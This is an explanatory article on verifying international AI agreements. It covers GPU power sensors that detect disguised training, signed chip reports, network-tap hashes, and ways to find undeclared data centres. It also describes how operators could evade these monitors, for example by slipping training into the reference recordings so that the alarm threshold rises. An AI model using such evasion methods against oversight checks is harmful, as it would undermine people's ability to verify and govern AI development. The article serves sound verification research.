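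The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was generating answers and 0.1% of idle ones. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete training episodes, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in work declared as inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

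There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is good for one GPU, but at the same rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is also very uncertain because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. A verifier would need a stricter alarm rule or an easy way to dismiss most alarms, such as comparing them with hashes from a network tap.

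### Spoiling the reference recordings

The operator's best chance to cheat is while the verifier is recording the declared work. If the operator forgets to declare something, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the GPU does it. In one test, the recordings left out idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

Other faults raise no alarms. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. Training scores are high, so the threshold rose, and the monitor then missed every window of the training run that most resembled declared work. It still raised no alarms on declared work. A verifier would have to test the monitor with well-disguised training to find the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

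Inspectors would therefore have to make sure the operator couldn't train anything during the recordings. They would also have to come back on several days, because when Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days.

These are the best published results for checking declarations with a physical sensor, but they come from one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector, and they didn't include the diluted low-rank adaptation that had caused problems for earlier detectors. The continuous monitoring test covered only training that alternated with inference.

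An alarm doesn't prove that a forbidden training run took place, because it was also on almost all the time while the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation.

### What each record misses

| Record | What it can show | What it misses | Physical access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature made in the chip | Which chip answered, what firmware it runs and, with a signed meter, how much work it did | Work the firmware doesn't log, and chips nobody enrolled | None for each check, but somebody must keep the owner from extracting the key |
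| Hashes from a network gateway | Whether traffic matches the declared jobs | Work whose results stay inside or leave by another route | Control of every cable that leaves the building, and guards or sensors around it |
| Power or current sensor | Whether a chip is busy, and whether its activity resembles the declared work | Which model or data the chip used, its exact number of operations, and work that closely imitates the declaration | A sensor on each chip or server that the operator can't touch, and inspectors present for the reference recordings |

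A signature can be sent from any country over an ordinary network, which suits an export regulator. Records made outside the chip require inspectors and equipment on site, so they better suit a treaty or data centres that have already agreed to close supervision. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, radio and sound emissions, and who enters the data centre.

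Records made outside the chip also have to reach the verifier without tampering, so the sensors and taps need their own signing keys, as do the seismic stations that monitor nuclear tests. Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots of growing hash trees, so that the verifier could tell whether the operator had dropped any hashes on the way.

Signed reports and outside measurements are most useful together. Suppose chip X signs a report that it performed 9.1 × 10¹⁵ operations between 14:00 and 15:00, but an electrical current sensor shows that it was working at full load the whole time. The signature is valid and the sensor can't measure the number of operations exactly, but a chip at full load should have performed about a hundred times as many. Either the signed reading is false or the chip was doing something that its meter doesn't count. To avoid such a mismatch, the operator would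 have to make both the meter and the sensor give misleading readings.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of these devices can find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, with inspections to confirm where they are and who owns them. Chips sold before such a system began would be harder to trace. Manufacturers could also build servers that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence, so that hidden ones soon become useless.

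The paper also relies on people to report a secret data centre, since any of its builders, electricity suppliers, maintenance staff or researchers could do so. The operator could be required to send relevant employees to regular private meetings in an office that the verifier controls. All the meetings would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the visit. Such programmes need no new technology, but the paper considers their effectiveness unclear, because a state might confine the secret to a few loyal staff.
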